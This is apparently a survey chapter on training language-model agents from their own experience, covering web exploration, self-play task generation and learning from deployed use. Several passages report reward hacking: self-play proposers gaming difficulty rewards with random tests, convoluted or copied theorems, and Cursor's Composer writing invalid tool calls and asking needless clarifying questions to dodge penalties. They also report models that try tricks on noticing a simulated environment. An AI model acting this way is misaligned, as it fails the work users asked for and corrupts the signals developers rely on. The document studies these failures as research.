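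### Exploring before there is a task

In *Training LLM Agents for Spontaneous, Reward-Free Self-Evolution via World Knowledge Exploration*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained agents to explore unfamiliar websites before receiving a task. The agent browses a site for up to 500 steps or 12 hours and writes a document of notes about it. It later answers questions about the site with these notes in its context.

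The exploration is reward-free only once training is over. During training, the reward for a set of notes $K$ was the improvement it brought on questions with known answers:

$$R(K) = \text{success with } K - \text{success without } K$$

If an agent answers 30 percent of the questions with the notes and 22 percent without them, the notes earn a reward of 0.08. Zhang and colleagues used 600 questions about 20 websites. They first had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, explore each site three times, and finetuned their own models on the exploration of each site that produced the best notes. Then they had their models explore the sites, and kept the explorations with the highest rewards in two rounds of rejection sampling.

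They tested the result on 1,427 questions about websites, after removing any that the models could answer from memory. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Notes the agent used | Qwen3-30B, WebWalker | Qwen3-30B, WebVoyager | Seed-OSS-36B, WebWalker | Seed-OSS-36B, WebVoyager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0 | 41.1 | 16.3 | 39.9 |
| By the same model, before training | 19.5 | 40.8 | 16.7 | 36.7 |
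| By a Gemini model, from a prompt alone | 29.9 | 55.9 | 31.3 | 56.8 |
| By the same model, after imitating the teacher | 38.2 | 51.5 | 28.6 | 56.0 |
| By the same model, after rejection sampling too | 40.9 | 57.4 | 37.5 | 56.8 |

Notes from the untrained models were useless or slightly harmful, so the models had to learn what was worth writing down before access to an environment helped. Most of the total gain came from distillation, in which the models imitated Gemini. The loop itself, two rounds of rejection sampling, added between 0.8 and 8.9 points. The weights store a skill at exploring rather than facts about each website, so the agent can use that skill on sites that didn't exist when it was trained.

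A more radical approach would reward novelty itself, so that developers need no questions. A common technique is to train a second network to predict something about what the agent does and to use its prediction error as the reward, since errors are larger in unfamiliar situations. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reviews attempts to apply this to language models. Methods that score each token take little compute, but they reward unusual wording as if it were useful exploration, and a model can raise its score by writing gibberish. i-MENTOR instead scores whole chains of reasoning, and only those that end in a wrong answer. INTUITOR rewards the model's confidence in its own output instead of novelty, which is close to the sharpening that Huang and colleagues describe.

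When a model acts in a real environment, developers can measure the novelty of the environment's responses instead of the model's writing. Gibberish then gets little reward, because most nonsensical commands return the same error message. But the output of a command that prints random numbers would look new every time.

IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* (2026) describes the most direct recent test, in which Induction Labs let a model choose what to explore in a computer terminal. This produced up to five times more diverse states. The company used the results to train a world model, which predicts how the terminal will respond, with no human-supervised data in that stage. On a terminal benchmark outside its training data, the world model beat GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose OpenAI model.

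If the result holds up, a model's own exploration can supply useful training data without anyone setting tasks or demonstrating solutions. But the comparison is narrow. A specialist trained on terminal data has an obvious advantage over a general model on a terminal benchmark, and GPT-5.6 Sol is older than GPT-6.2 Astra. Predicting a terminal's output is also a different skill from using one to complete tasks.

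### The case for experience

The best-known argument for this kind of data is *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025). David Silver led the AlphaGo project at Google DeepMind, and Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning. They argue that the data agents generate by interacting with their environments, which they call experience, will eventually far exceed the amount of human data used in today's systems.

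They argue partly that useful human data are running out, a familiar claim that the falling pretraining losses of 2026 make less pressing. The rest of their argument would hold even if human text were unlimited. New theorems, technologies and scientific results are by definition missing from existing text, so an agent that only imitates people can't learn them. A fixed procedure for producing synthetic data isn't enough either, because an agent that improves enough will outgrow it. But experience gets harder and more informative as the agent improves, because a better agent reaches situations that a worse one never would.

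Their main example is AlphaProof, the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated about 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker.

Silver and Sutton also want rewards to come from the consequences of an agent's actions. If people judge an agent's proposals in advance, the agent can't discover strategies that they fail to appreciate. Human feedback still counts as experience when it reports a result, such as how a cake tasted, rather than a guess based on the recipe. For broader goals, they suggest a network that turns a user's wish into measurable signals. "Improve my fitness" might become a combination of heart rate, sleep and steps, which the system would adjust if the user was dissatisfied.

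They warn that an agent without such contact would become an "echo chamber" of existing human knowledge. An agent trained on the reasoning of a thousand years ago would have explained physical problems in theistic terms, and more thinking in those terms would not have produced Newton's mechanics, which people reached through experiments.

This seems right for empirical questions, but the argument is weaker than it looks for mathematics, because the faster 3SUM algorithm came from a long session of reasoning, not a physical experiment. AlphaProof is also an unusually favorable example. A proof checker gives fast, reliable feedback, whereas feedback on a health assistant's advice might take months, and even then the user's health could have improved for some other reason.

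A different objection is that finding good experience can take too many attempts. *The Era of Exploration*, a blog post by yidingjiang, points out that without prior knowledge, reinforcement learning needs a minimum number of attempts that grows linearly with the number of combinations of situations and actions, and with the square of a task's length. For a language model, every possible text is a situation and every token is an action, so learning from scratch would be hopeless. Pretraining on human text makes learning feasible by concentrating the model's attempts on sensible actions. But it also limits what the model will try, which fits Yue and colleagues' finding that after reinforcement learning, models mostly reuse solutions they could already produce.

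On this view, human text and experience are less opposed than Silver and Sutton's two "eras" suggest. Silver and Sutton could accept much of this, since they expect agents to build on human data and list better exploration among the field's needs.

### Whether the world is too big to simulate

Sutton has since made a stronger claim, calling synthetic data "a big mistake" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast interview. He and Javed, his former student and co-founder of the company Oak Lab, base this on what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains many other agents. Whatever an agent knows is therefore a rough approximation, and the agent has to keep learning to fit that approximation to the part of the world it is in. A simulator is also a small program compared with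 the world, so data from it will be wrong in ways that matter.

Javed's example is a drone that navigates by echolocation, like a bat. To generate synthetic data for it, engineers would first have to understand the physics well enough to simulate it. They would not need that understanding if the drone learned from its own flights. One of the interviewers suggested that developers could keep whatever synthetic data lowered the model's loss. Javed replied that somebody still has to come up with the data, and asked who would do so if all the engineers at the big laboratories went on vacation.

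*The World Is Bigger!* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which the agent is a program running inside the computer that runs its world. It proves that such an agent is always constrained, whatever its capacity, so the hypothesis would still apply to agents on bigger computers. It also proves that the agent is equivalent to one that only partly observes an environment with infinitely many states. This rules out a perfect agent, but not an approximation that is good enough for a particular job. For example, the proof does not show that a delivery robot must keep learning forever to deliver parcels well.

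One interviewer said that many newer self-driving car companies had trained mainly in simulation and then adapted their systems to real roads, with good results. Javed answered that engineers must have corrected the simulation many times after comparing it with reality, and that an agent could do this itself. He accepts that agents should learn from simulators, provided they are "simulators they make themselves". This concession leaves synthetic data a large role, and the remaining dispute is over who corrects the simulator. He objects to human correction because it takes too much labor to repeat for every task, a practical objection that could change if models took over the engineers' work.

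Some worlds are small, and simulations of them differ little from reality. When an agent runs tests on a copy of the shop's code, the copy behaves almost exactly as the original does. Proof checkers and board games are also small worlds. Most of the loop's clearest successes come from small worlds, and the big world hypothesis gives no reason to doubt those successes, only a reason to doubt that they will carry over to tasks involving customers, machinery or weather. Even researchers who accept the hypothesis want simulators for some purposes. In *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024) call for artificial environments that are much too rich for an agent to store, so that researchers can test learning methods at a small scale.

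Sutton also complains that today's language models stop learning once they are in use, because their weights never change. This is becoming less true in one respect. Ou, in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, reports that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs of a board game. An agent can do this with fixed weights by keeping notes, as the website explorers do. Ten games can't show whether notes can replace changes to the weights over years of work.

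### Robots

Robots need data from acting more than software agents do, because human text contains little of what they have to learn. *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (O'Brien, 2026) describes a wave of companies founded on this idea. Fei-Fei Li, who runs one of them, contrasts language models, which learn the statistical structure of text, with world models, which learn how objects look from new angles and respond to force.

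Javed makes a related point with an example from speech. If he moved his tongue and lips exactly as Sutton does to pronounce "Paris", a different sound would come out, because their bodies differ. Each speaker therefore has to find the right muscle movements by trying. Similarly, demonstrations on another machine can show a robot with a worn motor or a new gripper roughly what to do, but the robot has to move its own arm to learn how the arm responds.

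A vision-language-action model is the robot counterpart of a coding agent. It takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup on the shelf", and produces motor commands instead of text. Developers typically start with a model pretrained on images and text and finetune it on demonstrations of a person operating the robot. The resulting trajectory has the same form as a coding agent's, with motor commands as the actions and the next camera images as the observations. A developer can mask the images or train the model to predict them.

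Imitation alone does not teach a robot or a software agent to recover from its mistakes. If the person operating a robot grips the cup correctly every time, the demonstrations never show what to do when the cup slips. A robot that makes a small error then ends up in a situation it has no data for, and is likely to make a bigger error. One remedy is to let the robot act and have a person take over when something goes wrong, so that the corrections cover the situations the robot's mistakes produce. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence trained a vision-language-action model called π*0.6 on both the robot's own attempts and human corrections.

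Failed attempts can also be useful for training. If a robot leaves the cup on the table instead of the shelf, developers can change the instruction to match what the robot did, which is called hindsight relabeling. AgentBrew does this for software agents.

Some robots that use a language model are not evidence for the loop, because the model learns only in context. If the model reads that a cup has fallen and writes a new plan, the robot will be no better at holding cups the next day unless someone trains the model on the record of that attempt.

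The main difficulty is the number of attempts required. DeepSeek-R1-Zero needed more than 5 million attempts in training. At one minute per attempt, that would take a single robot nine and a half years, or a hundred robots about five weeks, with no pauses for repairs or for resetting the objects. Robots may need fewer attempts because they can learn from demonstrations first, but they can't make attempts faster than real time.

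*World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) argues that this cost of interaction now holds such agents back, rather than the learning algorithm. It proposes training a model on large amounts of real-world data until it can imitate the environment, then letting the agent practice against the model. Computers can run many copies of this learned simulator at once and start it from any situation, but its errors accumulate. If each predicted step has a 98 percent chance of being accurate enough, and errors are independent, only 36 percent of 50-step simulated attempts will be accurate enough at every step. The agent may then learn to exploit something that would never happen in the real environment, so developers still need real attempts to check and correct the simulator.

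### What limits the supply

An environment for training needs more than a place to act. It needs a starting state, a task, and some way to judge the result, and people still supply much of this. Zhang and colleagues needed 600 questions with known answers to teach agents to explore without questions. For BenchFlow's *Feynman-0 Flash* (2026), an agent for scientific work, physicists wrote the research tasks on which the company trained an existing model, GLM-5.3-Flash, by reinforcement learning. Software engineering is easier because many projects already come with tests. (Models can also write tasks for themselves, which raises problems of its own.)

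Writing rewards can take as much work as writing tasks. In Princeton University's *Without feedback, AI systems learn to explore*, the computer scientist Benjamin Eysenbach describes users who write dozens of lines of code to tell a machine when it is 20 or 30 percent of the way to its goal. His group instead specifies only the goal and lets the machine learn how to reach it by exploring. The work doesn't involve language models, but it suggests that some of the effort of writing rewards is avoidable.

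Training also requires a way to reset the environment. GRPO compares several attempts at the same problem, so every attempt must begin from the same state. In the early-experience method, the agent also tries several actions from a single point in the middle of a task. Restoring a code repository from a saved copy takes seconds. But an agent on a live shopping site can't take back an order, and if a robot spills a drink, someone has to mop the floor and refill the cup. Developers can build practice copies of websites, but they have to keep them faithful to the originals.

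Long tasks make it hard to tell which actions deserve credit. A single reward at the end also reinforces mistakes that the agent later repaired. This effect should cancel out over many trajectories, since mistakes occur more often in failures, but longer tasks need more trajectories. The explorations that Zhang and colleagues collected from Gemini averaged 375 steps and about 3,300 tokens per step, or 1.2 million tokens each. If the number of attempts needed grew with the square of the task's length, as in yidingjiang's rule, a task of 375 steps would need about 1,400 times as many attempts as one of 10 steps. Pretrained models do far better than that worst case, but they still have this problem.

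Zhang and colleagues concluded that GRPO was impractical for them. Training on such long records took too much memory, and to score a single set of notes, another agent had to answer all the questions about that website. There were about 30 questions per website on average, and each could take up to 100 steps. The team instead ran two rounds of rejection sampling, whereas R1-Zero was trained for about 650 rounds.

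The number of rounds matters because developers can run attempts in parallel but can't start a new round until they have the results of the last one. The table shows how long 650 rounds would take if waiting for results were the only delay.

| Wait for a result | Time for 650 rounds |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 11 hours |
| 1 day | 1.8 years |
| 1 month | 54 years |

A test suite belongs in the first row. In machine learning research, where a single action may be to train a model, a result can take days, and in much of science it takes months. In *Scientific discovery as a training environment for Superintelligence*, shash42 notes that it can take a long time to find out whether a piece of research mattered, and that the resulting reward is noisy. Human scientists cope by choosing their experiments carefully, but the models shash42 consulted proposed far too many, though this evidence is anecdotal.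 Silver and Sutton see one benefit in the delay. Even a drug designed by an AI system has to go through trials, which take time, so dependence on physical experience may naturally limit how fast such systems improve themselves.

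## Tasks that models set themselves

The training loop needs problems as well as answers, and people usually write the problems. This is slow, and *Explorer-Zero* (2026) mentions one project that spent five months of human effort on it. A problem also stops being useful for training once the model solves it every time. A model that could write its own problems could keep producing new ones at the right difficulty for as long as its developers paid for the computation.

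### What board games provide

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program from 2017, learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself, given only the rules. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), it became stronger than the other programs in all three games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that in chess it examined about 80,000 positions per second, while its opponent Stockfish examined 70 million. AlphaZero had evidently learned from self-play which few moves were worth examining.

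Chess suits this method unusually well. The rules determine who has won, so the verifier is never wrong, and every position reached in play is a valid problem. The opponent is as strong as the player because it is the same program. One side's gain is the other's loss, so if the program finds a way to exploit a weakness, it soon has to play against that exploit and learn a defense.

A language model that writes exam questions for itself lacks these advantages. It can write questions that have no answer or whose answers nobody can check, and its questions don't automatically get harder as it improves. Hard questions aren't always useful to the model, whereas a strong opponent is nearly always useful to a chess program. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) requires generated tasks to be solvable, diverse and matched to the model's current ability.

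### Absolute Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, used a Python interpreter, the software that runs Python code, in place of the rules of chess. One language model has two roles. As the proposer it writes short programs, and as the solver it answers questions about them. Each question hides part of a triplet: a program, an input and the resulting output. Suppose the program sorts a list and returns the second number, the input is [7, 2, 5], and the output is 5. There are three kinds of question:

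- In deduction, the solver sees the program and the input and predicts the output.
- In abduction, the solver sees the program and the output and looks for an input. [1, 5, 8] would be correct too, since the program also returns 5 for it.
- In induction, the solver sees several inputs with their outputs and a short description, and writes the program. The interpreter tests it on further pairs that the solver hasn't seen.

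For deduction and abduction, a round of training works as follows:

1. The proposer sees a few earlier triplets and writes a new program and input that differ from them.
2. The interpreter runs the program twice. It rejects programs that crash, use forbidden system functions or give two different results. Otherwise the output completes the triplet, so nobody has to write an answer key.
3. The solver attempts the question several times, and the interpreter checks the answers.
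4. The proposer receives a reward that depends on how often the solver succeeded.
5. Reinforcement learning updates the model's weights for both roles.

If $s$ is the share of attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward is $1-s$, except that it is 0 when every attempt fails. The proposer therefore does best with problems that are hard but not too hard. For a problem with a true success rate of $p$ and $n$ attempts, the average reward is

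$$(1-p) - (1-p)^n$$

The first term is the failure rate, and the second removes the cases where all attempts fail. With eight attempts, the reward is highest at a success rate of about 26 percent.

| True success rate | Chance that all eight attempts have the same result | Proposer's average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 0.01 |
| 5% | 66% | 0.29 |
| 26% | 9% | 0.65 |
| 50% | 1% | 0.50 |
| 95% | 66% | 0.05 |

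The middle column matters because methods such as GRPO learn nothing from a problem when all the attempts succeed or all fail. (Zhao and colleagues average over all questions of the same kind, so in their system this holds only approximately.)

Problems on which a model's attempts all fail or all succeed give no signal, and they can be the large majority. In *SWE-growth*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a model try to fix each of 63 self-generated software bugs four times. All four attempts failed on 47 bugs and all four succeeded on 3, so 79 percent gave no signal.

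Absolute Zero raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder on code and mathematics from 40.2 to 50.4, which was 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on human-written problems. It raised the mathematics score alone by 15.2 points, although every training task was about code. Gains increased with model size, from 5.7 points with 3 billion parameters to 10.2 with 7 billion and 13.2 with 14 billion.

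Much of this gain probably came from abilities the models already had. Absolute Zero raised the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B to 46.8, but the instruction-following version of that model scores 46.7 without it. Qwen 2.5 models can also improve when the rewards are random. Llama 3.1, from a different family, gained only 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 from training on human-written problems.

Rewarding the proposer also made little difference. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver, the score fell by 1.4 points. *CompassPlay* (2026) repeated the comparison, with three runs of the full method and one of the solver-only version. The full method scored higher on code (56.9 against 55.0) but slightly lower on mathematics (47.7 against 48.0).

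One explanation is that a model can learn different things from equally hard problems. *CompassPlay* therefore rewards the proposer for a problem when training on it would move the model's weights in much the same direction as training on 32 reference problems with known solutions. This raised the scores to 58.4 on code and 50.4 on mathematics, though the mathematics gain is no larger than the variation between runs.

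### Software bugs made to order

Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, applied the idea to real software projects. Their agent, a model with 32 billion parameters, first damages a project and then repairs it. In the online shop, that might go like this:

1. The agent explores the project, works out how to run the tests, and writes a script that runs them.
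2. It deletes the function that adds up the cart, along with related code in other files, while keeping the shop runnable.
3. It removes `test_total`, which would have revealed the bug.
4. Software checks that tests which passed before the deletion now fail, and that every changed file contributes to the bug.
5. In its second role, the agent receives the damaged project and the removed test, which specifies what the code should do. It succeeds if all the tests pass.

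Before step 5, the software erases the project's version history so that the agent can't look up the original code there. Before the final check, it restores the original test files in case the agent has altered them. If a repair fails, the partly repaired code becomes a new problem. This kind of problem resembles a programmer's mistake more closely than a missing function does.

After 150 training steps, the agent's success rate had risen by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Throughout training, it outperformed the same model trained on human-written problem descriptions and tests.

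The instructions for creating bugs clearly affected how much the agent learned. When Wei and colleagues simply asked for bugs, the agent made trivial one-line changes and learned least from them. Deleting large pieces of code worked better, and mixing deletions with reversing past improvements worked best. Rewarding bugs of the right difficulty, however, was hardly better than rewarding any valid bug. Wei and colleagues suspect that a success rate estimated from eight attempts is too noisy for the agent to learn what makes a bug difficult.

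The method produced a much smaller gain when Liang and colleagues tried it, starting from 101 software issues and a different model. Their version raised the SWE-Bench Pro score only from 27.7 to 29.1 percent, about the size of the variation between evaluations. Wei and colleagues had started from a model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, so it probably had more room to improve.

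Xiao, Jiao and colleagues (2026) report a stronger result in *Socratic-SWE*. After each round, a larger model reads the agent's past attempts and writes notes on its recurring mistakes and successful repairs. The agent then creates bugs that target those weaknesses. For example, an agent that often edits a file without checking which other files depend on it would create bugs involving such dependencies. After three rounds of 12,000 tasks each, a 9-billion-parameter model improved from 42.6 to 50.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified. Wei and colleagues' method reached 47.0 percent with the same computing budget. The larger model's notes may account for part of the difference, and the system also relies on a set of trusted tasks to judge which new bugs are useful.

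### How a proposer can stall the loop

Wei and colleagues argue that a sufficiently clever proposer would stop the solver from learning anything useful. Their reward for the proposer is a rescaled version of the one in Absolute Zero, so it is also highest when the solver succeeds 26 percent of the time. A proposer could guarantee that rate with a test that passes at random 26 percent of the time, whatever the solver does. Banning random tests wouldn't prevent this, because a test could compute an effectively random number from the text of the solution.

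Even a proposer without such tricks could get stuck on one narrow skill. For example, it could pose only multiplication problems, adding digits whenever the solver improved. Wei and colleagues therefore advise developers to base problems on varied real code and to keep the proposer close to its original instructions.

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) saw a milder version of this when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model to prove theorems in Lean. One copy of the model wrote new theorems and a second copy tried to prove them. When the reward depended only on difficulty, more than 80 percent of the new theorems eventually had conclusions of the form "A or B or C", compared with less than 10 percent in the original collection. The second copy proved many of these convoluted theorems, but they did little to help it with the theorems it was supposed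 to prove.

Their remedy starts from 3,323 target theorems. For each one the solver hasn't proved, the proposer writes a simpler, related theorem. A third copy of the model, the guide, scores the new theorem for relevance and clarity. The proposer's reward is this score multiplied by the reward for difficulty.

After about 200 rounds, the small model had proved more of the targets than a model with 671 billion parameters proved in four attempts at each. This comparison favors the small model, which by then had made about 1,600 attempts at each target. A fairer comparison is with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same targets, which proved about 59 percent of them. A curve fitted to the results of guided self-play levels off at 67.1 percent. Without the guide, the fitted limit was 65.5 percent, so the guide accounts for only a small part of the gain. Showing the proposer the unproved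 targets seems to have mattered more, because self-play with neither the targets nor the guide did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning.

*CompassPlay* found a different shortcut in Lean. The proposer saw a theorem that the solver had already proved and wrote a new one. Its reward was higher if training on the new theorem would affect the weights in a similar way to training on the one it had seen. By round 75, near copies of the theorem it had seen made up 96 percent of its theorems. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty suppressed the copying.

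### Copies that debate

Subramaniam, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Multiagent Finetuning*, had copies of a model check one another's answers. The problems came from existing datasets or a simple generator, but training used no answer key:

1. Three copies, called generators, each answer the same problem.
2. Three more copies, called critics, read a summary of the other answers and write revised ones.
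3. The most common final answer counts as correct.
4. Each generator trains only on its own first answers that agree with the vote.
5. Each critic trains on its own debates that ended in the winning answer, including some where the first answer was different.

Each copy trains on a different part of the record, so the copies diverge. On the easier levels of a competition mathematics dataset, Phi-3, a model with 4 billion parameters, scored 45.6 percent alone and 53.4 percent in a debate without training. The trained group scored 58.8 percent after one round of training and 66.0 percent after five. Mistral, with 7 billion parameters, scored 22.5 percent after the first round and 28.2 percent after the fifth. When Subramaniam and colleagues finetuned a single model on the debates instead, its score peaked after one round and then fell.

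One measure of variety, the difference in meaning between answers, stayed about the same over five rounds. By a second measure, the answers of other copies became less probable under a held-out critic, which suggests that the copies were specializing. With a single finetuned model, both measures of variety fell.

The second measure shows only that the copies differ from one another, so each copy could still be repeating itself more and more. The vote also can't correct a mistake that most copies share, and running six models takes far more compute than running one.

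### What people still supply

Zhao and colleagues say their method uses "zero data", but this is true only of the problems and answers in that stage of training. The table shows what each system starts from.

| System | Starting model | Source of problems | Verifier | Format set by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Random weights | Its own games | Rules of the game | The game |
| Absolute Zero | Pretrained on human text and code | The model | Python interpreter | Three kinds of question |
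| Self-play SWE-RL | Pretrained and finetuned for code | The model, using human-written projects | The projects' tests | Instructions for making bugs |
| Guided self-play in Lean | Already trained to prove theorems | The model, using 3,323 target theorems | Lean | Theorems, and a scoring guide |
| Multiagent finetuning | Pretrained on human text | Existing datasets and generated arithmetic | Majority vote | Debate with fixed roles |

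Only AlphaZero started without human examples, and it still needed a game that people had invented. The language models all depend on pretraining, which teaches them what a sensible program or theorem looks like before they write any. The guide's instructions also took human work that is easy to overlook. Bailey and colleagues watched a long trial run, looked for flaws in the new theorems, and told the guide to give theorems with those flaws lower scores.

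Wei and colleagues object to "zero data" for a different reason. They argue that a person who could interact only with a Python interpreter might learn every detail of Python but not what programmers have learned from building real software. The interpreter adds computation but no facts about the world. Other systems therefore use outside material. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes R-Few, which uses labeled examples, and SPICE, which writes questions from documents.

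### How long the gains last

In theory, self-play can go on for a very long time. In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, Chen and Li (2026) model theorems as a network that links related ones. They prove that if the network is well connected, a proposer that moves through it at random is enough to make the number of proved theorems grow exponentially. But the proof only covers the number of theorems, and many could be as pointless as the long "or" statements.

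Actual systems have leveled off much sooner. *R-Diverse* (2026) tested R-Zero, which writes its own mathematics questions, on a 4-billion-parameter model. Its average mathematics score peaked at 49.1 in the third round and fell to 42.9 by the fifth. A modified version, which penalized questions that recycled earlier ones or tested the same skill in different words, was still improving in the fifth round, when it scored 52.6.

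Self-play can also halt if the solver's attempts become too uniform. If the solver makes nearly the same attempt at a problem every time, it either always succeeds or always fails on that problem, and the proposer gets no reward for any problem. Bailey and colleagues observed this with one common training algorithm, and avoided it by training only on correct proofs of theorems that the solver proved in at most half its attempts. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that Absolute Zero's outputs also became more uniform during training, though more slowly when the proposer role received no training.

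Starting with more source tasks helps only a little. Liang and colleagues added a stronger teacher model, whose solutions the student imitates when all its own attempts fail. The student's scores on SWE-Bench Pro leveled off at 32.0 percent with 101 source tasks, 32.6 percent with 400 and 33.3 percent with 1,000. On a separate test of command-line tasks, the student scored lowest with the largest set, at 16.1 percent, compared with 17.5 percent with the smallest.

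## Learning from deployed use

A model that sets its own tasks can only pose problems that software can check, but its users bring it other kinds of problems. The owner of the online shop might ask the coding agent to make the checkout page less confusing, and no test suite can check whether it succeeded. But the owner will react, perhaps by keeping the new page, editing it, complaining or undoing the change, and a month later the shop will have sold more or less than before.

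Developers can turn each of these reactions into a reward or a training example, and each can mislead them.

| What the user does | How developers can train on it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts or ignores a suggestion | Positive or negative reward | People accept code they haven't read |
| Keeps the model's edit or removes it later | Reward for edits that survive | An edit may survive because nobody looks at it again |
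| Asks for a correction | Train the model to prefer the corrected answer | The correction may suit only that user |
| Thanks the model | Treat the attempt as a success | People thank others for failed attempts too |
| Gets a result weeks later | Delayed reward | Something else may have caused the result |

### Accepted and rejected code

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has published the most detailed accounts of this kind of training. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit whenever they type a character or move the cursor. If the model is confident enough, the editor displays the prediction, and the programmer can accept it by pressing Tab. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) reports over 400 million requests a day. Even if only one request in ten led to a visible suggestion, users would give feedback on about 40 million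 suggestions a day, compared with the little over 5 million outputs on which DeepSeek-R1-Zero received feedback in its entire training.

Wrong suggestions distract people, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing. GitHub Copilot, a competing product, used a separate small model for this in 2022. It scored each situation on 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and hid any suggestion that scored below 15 percent. Cursor instead trained the Tab model itself by reinforcement learning. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

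$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore does best by showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 percent. The real reward also depends on the length of the suggestion and whether it leads to further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

To keep the data on-policy, Cursor has to release each new version to its users before the next training step. One cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours. At that pace, R1-Zero's roughly 650 training rounds would take about seven weeks, which is slow compared with running tests but fast for a process that depends on people.

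The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. If users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, the new one would make 79 suggestions in the same situations, and users would accept about 38 percent of them, or 30 again. Rejections would fall from 70 to 49. So the model seems mainly to have learned to hold back bad suggestions. Programmers will be glad of that, but it isn't evidence that the model got better at writing code.

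The definition of a rejection is partly arbitrary. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of the method, in which a plugin records a rejection if the user makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. The plugin can therefore record a rejection when the programmer has only looked away. Random errors like this average out over many users, but the time limit could also cause a systematic error that doesn't. Long suggestions take longer to read, so the model could learn to keep its suggestions short.

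### A coding agent updated every five hours

Cursor later applied a similar method to Composer, its coding agent. Training on real use avoids two problems with the simulated coding environments in which developers mainly train such agents. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) argued that the user is the weak point of these simulations, because a computer is much easier to imitate than the person giving it instructions. The simulated computer is imperfect too. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says that the model can sometimes tell that it is in a fake environment, and then tries tricks to get a better reward there.

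Each cycle starts with billions of tokens from people's sessions with the current version of the model. Cursor's software converts the users' reactions into rewards, and the training algorithm updates all the weights. The company then runs its own tests on the new version to check for unexpected regressions, and releases it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours.

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users at the same time. The share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28 percent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent, and response time fell by 10.3 percent. The improvements are small, and Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error. The faster responses may also have made some users more satisfied, regardless of the code's quality.

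Cursor also describes two cases of reward hacking. Composer reads files and runs commands by writing tool calls, and Cursor originally discarded any example in which the call was invalid. Composer learned to write invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never earn a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Later, Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

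Both hacks rely on an option with a reward of about zero. If an attempt has a 20 percent chance of earning 1 and an 80 percent chance of earning −1, its expected reward is −0.6, so the model scores higher by avoiding it. Cursor wanted this behavior from the Tab model, which should stay silent when a good suggestion is unlikely, but an agent that avoids every difficult task is much less useful.

Jackson and colleagues accept that real use gives a model more ways to cheat, but argue that it also makes cheating harder to hide, because users who are trying to get work done will notice. This is convincing for broken commands and pointless questions. It is less so for a security flaw in code that otherwise works, which would survive in the codebase and earn a good reward. (Users may also reward flattery, or try to corrupt the model on purpose.)

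Cursor still trains on simulated tasks. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, the company built the later Composer 2.5 by pretraining an open model, Kimi 2.5, further on code and then using reinforcement learning in a simulated version of its own software. Users now typically react within an hour of an edit, but the Composer team expects feedback to become less frequent and more informative as agents take on longer tasks in the background, because users will judge a finished piece of work instead of a single edit.

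### Corrections in conversation

Chat users rarely press a button to accept an answer, but they often say what was wrong with it. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu et al., 2025) used GPT-4o to classify the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 27 percent of the messages opened a conversation and 40 percent made a new request. In 26.5 percent, the user tried again with feedback, such as asking for more detail. Only 1.25 percent expressed satisfaction, so a developer who relied on positive feedback alone would have very little training data.

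In their main method, the model uses the correction in a user's next message to rewrite its original answer. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains the model to make the rewritten answer more probable relative to the original. A second method also covers requests that drew no feedback. A model writes a short description of each user from their past conversations, a reward model uses that description to score 64 candidate answers, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring candidates become the training pair.

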